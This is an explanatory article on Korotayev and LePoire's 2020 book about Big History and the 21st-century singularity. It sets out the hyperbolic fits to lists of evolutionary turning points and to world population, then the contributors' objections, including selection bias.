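# "The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures" (Korotayev and LePoire, 2020)

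## What the book is and what it contains

*The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures: A Big History Perspective* is a collection of 27 chapters about the pace of change on Earth. Its contributors ask whether that pace has followed one accelerating curve since life began some four billion years ago, and what happens when the curve reaches its mathematical limit this century. Springer published the 620-page book in January 2020 in its series World-Systems Evolution and Global Futures. One editor, Andrey Korotayev, is a Moscow social scientist who builds mathematical models of history and heads a laboratory at the Higher School of Economics that monitors the risk of political upheaval. The other, David LePoire, is a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States who took his first degree in physics and has long worked on energy and the environment.

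The contributors' backgrounds include archaeology, nuclear physics, cognitive science, mining science and pediatrics, according to Tony Harper's chapter-by-chapter review, *Fresh Look at the Global History* (2020). Several contributors do not accept the premise of the book's title.

### Big History and the two meanings of "singularity"

Big History is the study of the cosmos, Earth, life and humanity as one continuous history. Its best-known illustration is Carl Sagan's 1977 cosmic calendar, which compresses the age of the universe into a single year, so that all of written history falls in the last few seconds of 31 December. In *The Singularity in Big History*, a short summary of their own book, Korotayev and LePoire acknowledge that this choice of scale is somewhat paradoxical, since decision-makers today often look only about five years ahead, while the editors want to explain the present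 rapid change by going back billions of years. They do so because this change may be the latest part of a very old trend.

The word "singularity" has two meanings in the book. In mathematics, it is a point where a formula's value grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. The technological singularity is a supposed moment after which technology, usually through artificial intelligence, changes too fast for people to foresee or control.

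Korotayev and LePoire trace the technological idea of a singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled von Neumann's view that ever-faster technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) most of the credit for bringing the idea to the wider public. Korotayev also took from Kurzweil's book a series of turning points, from the emergence of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and looked for a formula to describe it.

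A mathematical singularity does not imply a technological one, though the two meanings are easy to confuse. If a formula fits the dates of past turning points and becomes infinite in, say, the 2020s, a reader may take that year as the date of the technological singularity. But nothing special has to happen that year, because whatever the formula described may have stopped following it by then.

Whether a curve has a singularity depends on the kind of growth. A quantity that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor in every equal period and never becomes infinite. A quantity that grows hyperbolically follows C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the singularity date, the year in which the quantity would become infinite. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and reach 2 after fifty years, one growing exponentially and the other hyperbolically with its singularity in year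 100.

| Year | Exponential (doubles every 50 years) | Hyperbolic: 100/(100 − year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | no finite value |

With slightly noisy data, the two curves are hard to tell apart for the first 50 years. After that, the hyperbola doubles in 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, doubling infinitely many times before year 100. The curves diverge because their feedback differs. Exponential growth is proportional to a quantity's size and hyperbolic growth to the square of its size, so a quantity that has doubled grows twice as fast if it is exponential and four times as fast if it is hyperbolic.

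The book's central quantity is the macrodevelopment rate, the number of phase transitions per year. "Phase transition" is the book's term for a major turning point in the history of life or society, such as the origin of farming. The rate is 1 divided by the number of years between successive transitions, so a gap of a thousand years gives 0.001 per year and a gap of ten years gives 0.1. If the rate followed a hyperbola, the gaps would shrink to zero at t*, with infinitely many transitions before then. That cannot happen in real societies, so anyone who accepts the curve also has to explain how the trend ends.

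### The two arms of evolution

The opening chapter, *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Panov, LePoire and Korotayev, 2020), sets out the editors' framework. It divides the history of the universe into two "arms". The first is the development of matter and energy into galaxies, stars and planets after the Big Bang, which slows down over time. The second is the accelerating growth of complexity in life, humans and civilisations, and it is the book's main concern.

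Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, had found his own accelerating curve before Korotayev's analysis. The three authors later joined Leonid Grinin, a theorist of history who also writes in the book, to set out the framework in more detail. *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, by Panov, LePoire and colleagues, follows each arm step by step. On the first arm, many changes occur within three minutes of the Big Bang, and then the pace drops. Quarks bind into protons and neutrons, protons capture electrons to make hydrogen, and hydrogen and helium gather into stars. On the second arm, complex organic molecules give rise to simple cells. Several simple cells combine into the larger kind with a nucleus, colonies of those become animals and plants, and individual animals of one species form societies. Each new level contains the old one as its parts. The introduction calls this evolution's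 conservatism, because evolution works only with material that already exists.

The pattern weakens where the arms meet. Stars make the heavy elements that life needs, but a carbon atom does not contain a star the way an animal contains cells. Making those elements also depends on what looks like a coincidence. Carbon nuclei have an excited state whose energy almost matches that of colliding helium and beryllium nuclei, and without it stars would not produce heavy elements as they do. Panov and colleagues compare this match to a key and a keyhole.

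They also wonder whether a third arm is about to begin, perhaps another slowing one, and whether its joint with the second will be just as odd. They bring in artificial intelligence at this point. A machine intelligence that surpassed people in every respect could continue to evolve without them, much as carbon persists without the star that made it. If machines and human minds instead remain in symbiosis, the new level will contain the old one, as new levels usually do. They concede that they may not yet have formulated these questions correctly.

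The two arms help organize known facts, but they are not evidence for any particular curve. "Accelerating" can describe either exponential or hyperbolic growth, and of the two, only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

### The parts and their chapters

*The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures* has three introductory chapters, four titled parts and a conclusion. Other descriptions divide it differently. Springer's blurb lists a fifth part on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), but no part has that title. The subject comes up in chapters by Panov and by Claudio Maccone. Harper lists "Perspectives and Perceptions" as a separate section but reviews its chapters together with those of the fourth part. Chapter numbers also differ between databases. Springer's identifiers run from 1 to 27, in the same order as on Altmetric's page tracking attention to the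 book.

Korotayev's 57-page "Re-analysis" (chapter 2) follows the overview and contains the book's central calculation. In chapter 3, LePoire surveys the singularity concept within Big History.

In **Part I, "Historical Mega-Trends" (chapters 4 to 10)**, the contributors look for the acceleration in separate records of life, technology, energy and information. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a dissenter, opens with a four-page update of his earlier work on the growth of complexity. Alexey Fomin traces hyperbolic evolution "from biosphere to technosphere". Sergei Tsirel compares geological, biological and social evolution and considers what might limit their rates. Ken Solis and LePoire write about information processing. LePoire and Mathew Chandrankunnel argue that more complex systems need a larger flow of energy to keep going. Sergey Grinchenko and Yulia Shchapova derive the singularity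 by deduction.

In the remaining chapter in this part, Plebe and Perconti revisit their 2013 argument that progress in artificial intelligence would slow down, in light of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). They now allow for a different kind of singularity. As smart devices spread through society, thoughts may become separated from any thinker who produced them, resulting in a "broken intelligence" that nobody owns or uses. They consider this more likely than the usual superintelligence.

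**Part II, "Models,"** consists of two chapters (11 and 12) with opposing views. LePoire and Tessaleno Devezas review the standard models and the near-term signs of a singularity in 12 pages. The economist Graeme Snooks argues over 39 pages that the singularity is not a scientific concept and that the long trend of history is exponential.

In their summary of the book, Korotayev and LePoire list the questions that the modellers leave open. One is whether the rate of change will rise further, level off, fall or collapse at the singularity date. Another is what causes the trend. Possible causes include energy, environment, information and the mathematics of growth alone. The simplest of the models starts from exponential growth and adds collective learning, the accumulation of knowledge across people and generations, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

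**Part III, "Future Implications" (chapters 13 to 20),** covers what comes next and how people should prepare. Elise Bohan proposes Big History as a "roadmap". Akop Nazaretyan gives it a role in education and sketches a curriculum for the generations who will live after the singularity. In the book's longest chapter, Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev measure the speed of technological progress across four stages that Leonid Grinin calls production principles: hunter-gatherer, agrarian, industrial and scientific-cybernetic. In a separate chapter, the two Grinins describe the "cybernetic revolution" they believe is under way.

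Cadell Last writes on the global brain, an intelligence that would emerge from the worldwide network of people and machines. David Baker connects complexity with energy and with strategic foresight, the organised study of possible futures. Another chapter by Tsirel covers the strains that future technology will put on society, and the part ends with Panov's chapter on science, space and SETI after the singularity.

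The chapters in **Part IV, "Epistemology and Ontology" (chapters 21 to 26)**, share the questions of how anyone can know that the trend is real and what sort of thing it is. The title, which refers to the theories of knowledge and of what exists, fits the contents only loosely. Maccone's mathematics is the heaviest in the book. He models the number of living species as a random process and uses Shannon entropy, a measure of information, to express how far a species has evolved. Marc Widdowson tries to reconcile Modis's data with Panov's, and Panov's model with Korotayev's. Sergey Malkov compares singularities in biological and social evolution.

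Sergey Dobrolyubov treats the transition to a single global society as the singularity of social evolution. According to the P2P Foundation's summary, *Transition to Global Society as a Singularity*, he divides social evolution into adaptive, structural and cognitive phases, each with its own means of competition between individuals and between societies. The rise of farming separated the first two phases, and the global transition will separate the last two. John Torday, working from cell biology, treats evolution as the mechanism that drives Big History. Korotayev then rejects the suspicion that the acceleration exists only in the observer's perception.

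LePoire and Korotayev wrote the conclusion (chapter 27). One or both editors wrote or co-wrote nine of the 27 chapters, including the conclusion and the three that introduce the subject. Critics get a serious hearing, but within the editors' framing of the subject.

### How the contributors read the curve

In their summary, Korotayev and LePoire name three interpretations of the trend: a technological singularity, a bounded logistic pattern and no pattern at all. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises at an increasing rate until an inflection point, then slows and levels off. The chapters divide roughly among these interpretations, though some authors fit more than one.

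Both editors expect a slowdown. Korotayev treats the singularity date as an inflection point, after which the pace of global evolution gradually falls. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire accepts that change appears to have grown hyperbolically but does not expect this to continue. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev also expect slowing, but only after a further burst of technological growth. Widdowson sees a chain of S-curves inside one large S-curve, with each smaller curve taking over where the last one bends. Malkov explains hyperbolic growth as the mark of a transition in which a revolutionary innovation opens new room to expand, growth feeds on itself until something checks it, and a slower period follows. The slowdown this group expects lies at or beyond the end of their data. Because the rising half of an S-curve can look much like runaway growth, the fit to past dates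 cannot by itself show that growth will slow.

Other contributors expect a deep break. Nazaretyan had earlier written, in *Mega-History and the 21st-century singularity puzzle*, of a global "polyfurcation" near the middle of the century, when history could branch onto several very different paths. Panov expects evolution to enter a new regime, and Last looks forward to the global brain. Dobrolyubov also expects a break, but puts his singularity much further off than the others do. Bohan is more guarded, predicting in *Threshold 9: Big History as a Roadmap for the Future* enough social disruption in the near future to call for a common framework of understanding, even if no technological singularity ever occurs.

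The skeptics in the book raise different objections. Snooks accepts that there has been a long acceleration but disputes its shape. Modis regards the forecast of a singularity as speculation. In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire expects the rate of change to fall, and contrasts this with Kurzweil's view that it will keep rising. Plebe and Perconti doubt that superintelligence will arrive. Their argument is about what kind of intelligence machines can have, so even a perfect fit to Korotayev's dates for turning points in history would not affect it.

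## The case for one curve of acceleration ending in the late 2020s

Korotayev builds his case on two lists of turning points, which Theodore Modis in Geneva and Alexander Panov in Moscow compiled independently. He turns each list into a series of rates, fits a curve to it, and gets nearly the same formula both times. The formula for Modis's list becomes infinite in 2029, and the one for Panov's in 2027. A much older formula for world population becomes infinite in November 2026, and Korotayev argues that the closeness of these dates is more than a coincidence.

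Korotayev published the calculation as an open article in 2018, as the book's second chapter in 2020 and as a reprint in 2025, with the same singularity dates each time. In the 2018 abstract, he wrote that the population formula fits almost perfectly, without giving an end date for the fit. The abstract of *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (the chapter subtitled "A Re-analysis", not the overview with the same main title) limits the claim to the years "up to the early 1970s". The main text of the 2018 article sets the same limit.

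### Two lists of turning points

Kurzweil printed several graphs of accelerating change in *The Singularity Is Near*. Korotayev analysed the one based on Modis's list because he could not trace the data behind another that he found slightly more convincing. Modis starts with the Big Bang, which Kurzweil left out. The remaining 27 milestones run from the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis places five years before 2000. They include the first flowering plants (139 million years ago), the first orangutan (16.5 million), the domestication of fire (325,000) and agriculture (11,000). Some milestones combine several developments, such as the one dated 50 years before 2000, which covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik.

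Panov lists 20 phase transitions, which he calls "biospheric revolutions". The list starts with the origin of life four billion years ago and continues through the poisoning of early microbes by oxygen, the end of the dinosaurs, standardised stone tools, farming, the first states, and the industrial revolutions. It ends with the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991. Korotayev uses the 1991 entry only to measure the gap that begins with the information revolution of 1950.

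Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both Modis's and Panov's lists. Both also have an entry for about 1950, but under different names. They shared no sources. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works or Russian translations. Panov first read Modis's article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Korotayev took Panov's dates from his 2005 Russian paper because the English version also cites the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had used.

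This makes copying very unlikely, but it does not rule out a shared tendency to pick more events from recent times, which is the basis of the charge that the fit is built into the lists. Korotayev himself had doubts when he first saw the lists, and he began to take them seriously only when his two fits agreed. He still has many complaints about how the events were chosen, described and dated.

### From gaps to a formula

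Kurzweil plotted the number of years from each event to the next. Panov plotted the inverse, the macrodevelopment rate. For instance, the 41 years between 1950 and 1991 give a rate of 1/41, or 0.024 transitions per year, which Korotayev assigns to 1950, the start of the gap.

He then plots each rate against the time left until the singularity date, t\*. Because t\* is unknown, he looks for the date that lets a curve of the form C/(t\* − t)^β best fit the data. The exponent β sets the shape of the curve, and when β is exactly 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola. R² measures the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit.

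| List | Best-fitting t\* | C | β | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2029 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 2027 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 0.9991 |

Korotayev found the exponents more impressive than the dates. Both exponents are so close to 1 that he drops them, which leaves 2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list and about 1.9/(2027 − t) for Panov's.

Rounding the first numerator to 2 makes the formula easy to check. In 1829, 200 years before the singularity date, the rate is 2/200, or one transition per century. In 29 CE it is 2/2,000, or one per millennium. Some 200,000 years ago it was about one per 100,000 years, and two billion years ago about one per billion years. At any point, the wait for the next transition is roughly half the time left until 2029.

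The table below compares some of the gaps between dates in Panov's list with those the fitted curve gives. Where Panov gives a range of dates, the table uses the midpoint, as Korotayev does.

| Transition | Date | Years to the next transition | Years according to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion | 2.6 billion |
| End of the dinosaurs | 66 million years ago | 43.5 million | 42 million |
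| First stone tools | 1.8 million years ago | 1.15 million | 1.1 million |
| Fire, *Homo erectus* | 650,000 years ago | 250,000 | 390,000 |
| Farming | 10,500 years ago | 5,000 | 6,100 |
| Printing, first industrial revolution | 1500 | 335 | 300 |
| Steam and electricity | 1835 | 115 | 110 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | 41 | 43 |

The curve fits most rows well, though it overestimates the gap after the entry for fire by more than half. An error of that size hardly lowers R², because the rates span almost eight powers of ten. The high R² therefore supports the overall slope of the curve, but it does not show that the formula can date any particular transition.

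### Why Korotayev says Kurzweil misread his own graph

Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential. Korotayev objects that an exponential curve has no singularity date, so if Kurzweil were right, the milestones could not be used to estimate one.

A graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the value by ten, distinguishes an exponential from a hyperbola. The exponential is a straight line, while the hyperbola bends upwards, as the transformed milestones do. When both axes are logarithmic, the hyperbola becomes a straight line, and the milestones fall along one. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, the reprint of his chapter, also reports the best exponential fit to Modis's list, which has an R² of only 0.2755, compared with 0.999 for the hyperbola.

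Korotayev is puzzled that Kurzweil knew the right formula. A few pages after his graph of milestones, Kurzweil explains a mathematical singularity and illustrates it with a curve of the form 1/x. The hyperbola that fits his milestones differs only in its numerator, which is about 2 instead of 1. Kurzweil put the singularity at 2045 in his book. The fitted date is 2029, which is also when Kurzweil forecast in 2016 that people might begin to live forever.

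The hyperbola clearly describes these 27 dates better, but the comparison doesn't show whether the dates are a fair record of evolution.

### Panov's shrinking phases

Panov reached his own singularity date by a different method. He assumed that each phase of evolution is shorter than the previous one by a constant factor, α. The dates of the transitions then close in on a limit:

tₙ = t\* − T/αⁿ

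Here n is the number of the transition, tₙ is its date, and T is the whole period under study, about four billion years. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log(t\* − tₙ) = log T − n log α, whose slope gives α. Panov found an α of 2.67 and a limit in 2004, one of several singularity dates that differ from Korotayev's.

Dividing four billion years repeatedly by 2.67 gives 1.5 billion, 560 million, 210 million and 79 million years. Panov's first four transitions after the origin of life come at 1.5 billion, about 550 million, 235 million and 66 million years ago. Later transitions match less closely. If T is exactly four billion years, the formula puts the twelfth transition, the start of farming, about 30,000 years before the limit, while Panov's list puts it 9,000 to 12,000 years ago. The factor of 2.67 describes the average step, and individual dates can differ from the formula's by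 a factor of two or three.

Panov's rule also leads to a hyperbola. If the count of transitions, n, rises by one each time the remaining years shrink by a factor of α, the rate of transitions must be

dn/dt = 1/(ln α × (t\* − t))

With α at 2.67, the numerator is 1.02, about half the value in Korotayev's fit. The two differ because Korotayev assigns each rate to the start of its gap, when more time is left before t\*. Alexey Fomin, another contributor to the book, found that assigning it to the middle of the gap brings the numerator close to 1. Panov noticed that 2.67 is near the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.718. If α were exactly *e*, the numerator would be exactly 1. He left open whether this has any deep meaning, and Korotayev agrees with him.

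### The population equation of 1960

In a famous paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to the size of the world's population between 1 and 1958 CE. They had 24 estimates to work with, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. Their formula is

N = C/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people. The decimal date corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. It was the birthday of Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who led the work, and the paper itself gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

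Korotayev rounds the exponent to 1 and the date to 2027, which gives a population of 215,000/(2027 − t) million in year t. This formula fits the estimates for 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996. It has the same form as his formulas for the two lists and the same date as his formula for Panov's list.

However, von Foerster's hyperbola gives the number of people, while Korotayev's gives the yearly rate of transitions. The total number of transitions grows much more slowly, as a logarithm, and the yearly increase in population grows faster, with the square of (2027 − t) in the denominator. So Korotayev has to explain why the *rate* of major change should grow in the same way as the *size* of the population.

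His answer is that more people make more inventions, and inventions allow the Earth to support more people. He draws on several earlier models, including one that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Kremer argued that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If the share of effort devoted to research stays constant, a population twice as large will therefore produce new technology twice as fast. If population also grows in step with what technology can support, its percentage growth is proportional to its size, which gives a hyperbola. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, a mathematician's account of the 1960 paper, contrasts this with bacteria in an ideal environment, which double every few hours but cannot think of ways to speed up their growth.

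Two findings seem to confirm the link between population and transitions. Fomin calculated that during human history the world's population grew about 2.8 times from one of Panov's transitions to the next, while the gaps between them shrank by a similar factor. In a test that the reprint adds to the 2018 version, Korotayev finds a correlation of 0.997 between Kremer's population estimates and the macrodevelopment rates from Panov's list, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With a separate list of technological transitions by Leonid Grinin, the correlation is 0.992 for the period from 8000 BCE to 1950.

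Neither finding adds much independent support. A quantity that grows hyperbolically doubles whenever the time left before the singularity halves, and the same holds for any other factor. Fomin's match therefore follows from the algebra once population and Panov's dates both give 2027 as the singularity date. Any two series that rise steeply towards the same year will also correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. Kremer's argument gives a plausible reason for a connection, but these numbers would look much the same without one.

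The mechanism also covers only a small part of the curve, because it depends on inventors and there were none for almost all of the four billion years. Korotayev claims the link with population only for the human period. For the rest, he can point to earlier research in which he and his colleagues fitted similar hyperbolas to biological evolution. He writes that he would not take the nearly identical dates of 2027, 2027 and 2029 too seriously and that "there is a very high degree of coincidence here".

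### Population when the date arrived

Taken literally, the formula for Modis's list gives two transitions in 2028 alone, each on the scale of farming or the printing press. Korotayev rejects this literal reading, and his main evidence is the change in population growth. The UN figures below come from the Population Division's 2024 revision, and the 2026 figure is a projection.

| Year | 215,000/(2027 − t) million | UN figure |
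|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.8 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 2000 | 8.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| Mid-2026 | 430 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula's population estimate was about 2 per cent too high in 1970, almost 30 per cent too high in 2000, and more than 50 times the actual population by mid-2026. The 1960 paper gave the singularity date a margin of error of five and a half years, but moving the date that much later, with the same constant, still gives an estimate that is far too high, about 39 billion people in November 2026.

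The growth rates show the break more clearly. On the hyperbola, world population's yearly growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until the singularity, so it should have risen from 1.8 per cent in 1970 to 3.7 per cent in 2000. Instead it fell from about 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent over those years, and it is now below 1 per cent.

The year the population visibly left the curve depends on the constant in the formula. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday, the world had more people than von Foerster's original formula gave. Korotayev's version uses a larger constant, and by then it gave a figure well above the actual population. Korotayev puts the turning point at 1973, when the acceleration began to give way to a long slowdown. The slowdown is part of what demographers call the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates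 follow.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster wrote partly tongue in cheek and expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population. Korotayev likewise reads the 1960 result as a sign that the old pattern of growth was about to end, which it did within about a decade.

### From explosion to inflection point

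Korotayev applies this interpretation to the two lists. Since population growth stopped accelerating some decades before its singularity date, he expects the macrodevelopment rate to do the same and believes it already has. He therefore interprets 2027 and 2029 as being near an inflection point.

Others share his view. Modis places the peak rate of change around 2000 and expects a decline afterwards, and Panov studied a slowdown in science and technology soon after his calculation. In work from 2013 that Korotayev quotes, LePoire argues for a slowdown because energy costs more, natural resources are limited, fundamental discoveries in physics have become rarer, and societies must spend more on looking after the environment. LePoire adds that if discovery follows an S-curve, half of the discoveries are still to come at the inflection point.

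The population record shows that a hyperbola can fit for centuries and then fail well before its singularity date. This is a good reason not to expect an explosion in 2027 or 2029, but it is weaker evidence that technology has begun to slow. Modis's last milestone dates from about 1995 and Panov's from 1991, so neither list can show a slowdown since then.

Korotayev's mechanism does not clearly lead to a slowdown either. If transitions occur at a rate proportional to the number of people, the rate should level off when population does, and fall only when population falls. Together, his formulas for Panov's list and for population give one transition about every 45 years for the 2.5 billion people of 1950, close to the 41 years in the list, and one about every 14 years for today's 8.3 billion. A slowdown therefore needs an additional cause, such as the ones LePoire lists.

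The link between population and invention might also weaken. In his blog post *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019) accepts that slower population growth cancelled von Foerster's singularity by slowing the supply of new researchers. He suggests that artificial intelligence could restart the acceleration by turning money directly into researchers. Technology could then speed up again even if the human population stopped growing, and the population figures for 2026 would not predict this.

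## Objections to the curve and how the book was received

Several contributors reject Korotayev's curve. Graeme Snooks and Theodore Modis dispute its shape, while Sergey Malkov and Sergey Dobrolyubov doubt that biology and human history follow one path to the same date. There is also a statistical problem, because a list of milestones can produce the same hyperbola even if evolution never accelerated.

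### Exponential, logistic or hyperbolic

Snooks asks in his chapter title whether singularity is a scientific concept or a construct of metaphysical historicism. Historicism, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, is the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. Harper reports that Snooks accuses the singularity modellers of misapplying evidence to simple models of limited use. Snooks wants detailed historical measurement to come before mathematics. His own measurements give an exponential trend, and if he is right, there is no singularity date to calculate.

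Other writers often cite Snooks as a founder of the idea he rejects. Dobrolyubov notes in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase* that Russian scholars call the hyperbola the "Snooks-Panov vertical". Nazaretyan counts Australian work among the independent calculations behind his forecast of a mid-century break. Korotayev objects that Snooks never calculated a singularity date.

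Part of the disagreement may come from whether change is plotted against the number of transitions or against years. Panov's phases shrink by a constant factor, so the rate of change grows exponentially with the number of transitions but hyperbolically over years. Harper thinks the chapters by Widdowson and Korotayev may resolve the conflict. However, if Snooks's exponential is over calendar time, the two sides disagree about the facts and the chapters cannot reconcile them. Korotayev's exponential fit to Modis's list is very poor, but this does not show who is right, because Snooks relies on other data.

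Snooks has some support from outside the book. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) describes how the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over two million years and found that a few exponential phases fitted better than a hyperbola. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting phase, every 909 years in the farming phase and every 6.3 years in the industrial phase. In this account, the growth rate stays steady for long periods and then jumps.

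Modis compiled one of Korotayev's two lists, but in his chapter he calls forecasting a singularity "pure speculation". He had already argued with Kurzweil over the same data. According to Sandberg, his 2006 reply questioned the independence of the data, Kurzweil's methods and the assumption that technological growth accelerates.

Modis assumes that each milestone adds complexity in inverse proportion to the time until the next one, so a milestone followed by a 40-year gap adds a thousand times as much as one followed by a 40,000-year gap. Under this assumption, a logistic curve fits the growth of complexity best, and the present falls near its midpoint. Korotayev uses the same numbers, 1 divided by each gap, as his macrodevelopment rate. He treats them as transitions per year rather than amounts of complexity, and counts each transition as adding one equal level.

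The list of dates is not enough to tell which assumption is right, because neither man measured complexity separately. In a special issue of the Journal of Big History (2024), Nick Nielsen writes that the field has no agreed definition or measure of complexity. Modis's midpoint is also uncertain because data from the rising half of a logistic curve provide little information about its ceiling. Logistic growth follows the equation X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the quantity, r sets the speed and K is the ceiling. While X is far below K, the ceiling barely affects growth.

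Widdowson uses nested S-curves to reconcile Modis's list with Panov's. If an innovation such as farming begins, spreads and then reaches a limit, one compiler might date it from its start and another from when it spread fastest. Their dates would differ, but the long trend would be the same. François Meyer and Jacques Vallee made a similar argument in 1975, that hyperbolic growth in many technologies was made up of smaller logistic curves. But the scheme could fit almost any list, because whoever draws the smaller curves chooses how many there are and where each begins.

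### Whether the turning points are comparable

Malkov accepts that biological and social systems can both grow hyperbolically. In Harper's summary, they share a mode of change but not a singularity. If so, each burst of growth could have its own end date, and a single date for four billion years of history would come from joining separate episodes.

Dobrolyubov objects to Panov's list of transitions. He argues that a mathematical singularity needs a quantity that means the same thing throughout, such as the number of people or the number of transistors on a chip. Panov's list combines different kinds of events, including the Cambrian explosion, the first cities and the spread of electricity. Counting each as one transition treats the arrival of the internet as equal to the arrival of farming.

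Dobrolyubov also thinks the later entries are too local. He sees the last four phases in the schemes of world history that Panov drew on as phases of European civilisation. Greece and Rome went through similar stages before they collapsed, and historians now compress those stages into a single step. If the modern West collapsed too, later historians might compress its industrial and digital revolutions in the same way, and their lists would no longer show much of the recent acceleration.

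In 2015, as a scientific joke, Korotayev applied the hyperbolic model to events of antiquity and got an "Archimedes singularity" in 115 CE. The Roman world continued after that date, so a hyperbola that fits one civilisation's rise does not necessarily describe humanity as a whole.

For his own model, Dobrolyubov measures the largest type of society with a shared identity. He dates the first settlements to 10,000 BCE, chiefdoms to 8000, complex chiefdoms to 5000, city-states to 3000 and territorial states to 1500. The first nation, in his view, was Roman Italy in 27 BCE. He fits these dates with a straight line:

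T(n) = −11,214 + 1,893n

Here n is the step number and T is its year, with negative numbers for BCE. The calculated year is 2037 for the seventh step, a united society on the scale of Europe, and 3930 for the eighth, a global society. Harper also reports 3930 from the book, while the abstract of Dobrolyubov's chapter rounds it to about 4000 CE.

The equation does give 3930, but an ordinary least-squares line through the six dates above gives 2,039 years per step and puts the global society near 4590. The result also depends heavily on which societies Dobrolyubov counts. He leaves out the hunter-gatherer bands of 40,000 BCE, arguing that societies then evolved by a different mechanism. Including them would add a gap of 30,000 years at the start, and the trend would look like acceleration again. He also allows that the West might complete the global transition itself within 250 to 500 years.

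### How a list can produce a hyperbola

Suppose someone lists four events that happened 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. They could be royal weddings.

| Years ago | Years to the next event | Events per year | Rate × years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.00011 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.0011 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.011 | 1.11 |
| 10 | none yet | | |

The rate is always 1.11 divided by the number of years ago, which gives a perfect hyperbola with an exponent of 1 and a singularity date of today. This result depends only on the list of events thinning out evenly with age.

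If each event is r times as old as the next, the numerator is r/(r − 1). When r is 2, the numerator is exactly 2, close to Korotayev's 2.054 and 1.886. This makes the match between his two formulas less surprising than it seems, since both lists spread at most a few dozen events over billions of years, thin out fairly evenly going back in time, and end near the compiler's own time.

Other scaling factors also give an exponent of 1. In the 2024 special issue, Nick Hoggard proposes a sequence with a factor of about 4.67, and Sergey Grinchenko proposes one with a factor of about 15. Guest editors LePoire, Korotayev and Leonid Grinin conclude from this variety that the field needs more precise criteria for choosing sequences.

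The arithmetic also makes a close fit easy to get. The gap after an event cannot be longer than the event's age, because the next event has already happened. From the origin of life to farming, every gap in Panov's list is between 38 and 80 per cent of the age of the event that begins it. On a graph that spans almost eight powers of ten, points within such a narrow band lie close to a line.

Even so, chance alone would not give Korotayev's R² of 0.999. Twenty events placed at random, with equal odds in every power of ten, would have an expected R² of roughly 0.96. The real lists are more regular, perhaps because evolution had such a rhythm, or perhaps because the compilers merged events that lay close together, as Modis sometimes did.

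A decade before the book appeared, Sandberg warned about selection bias in studies of "paradigm shifts". He said that these studies have few data points, that people know more about recent times, and that events close to us may seem more dramatic. Researchers can also easily pick events that fit their expectations, even unconsciously. He added that people who believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try fitting that kind of curve.

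Korotayev's first reply is that Modis and Panov compiled their lists independently. The lists could still share a bias, since Modis and Panov both worked around 2000 and relied on modern scholarship, which has far more evidence about the last thousand years than about any thousand years of the Stone Age. Two lists with different events may give the same formula because evolution has a deep regularity, or because the formula hardly depends on the events.

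*How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (Korotayev, 2020), the book's penultimate chapter, is his second reply. It considers whether the pattern comes from the Weber–Fechner law of perception, under which equal ratios feel like equal steps. If the law applies to time, the period from 10 to 100 years ago would feel as eventful as the period from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. Korotayev concedes that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but he attributes the pattern in the two lists mainly to real acceleration.

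His best evidence for real acceleration is world population, not the lists of milestones. Population is a single quantity, so nobody has to choose which events to count, and it followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s. Sandberg agrees that population models may be less biased, but notes that they do not necessarily track technology.

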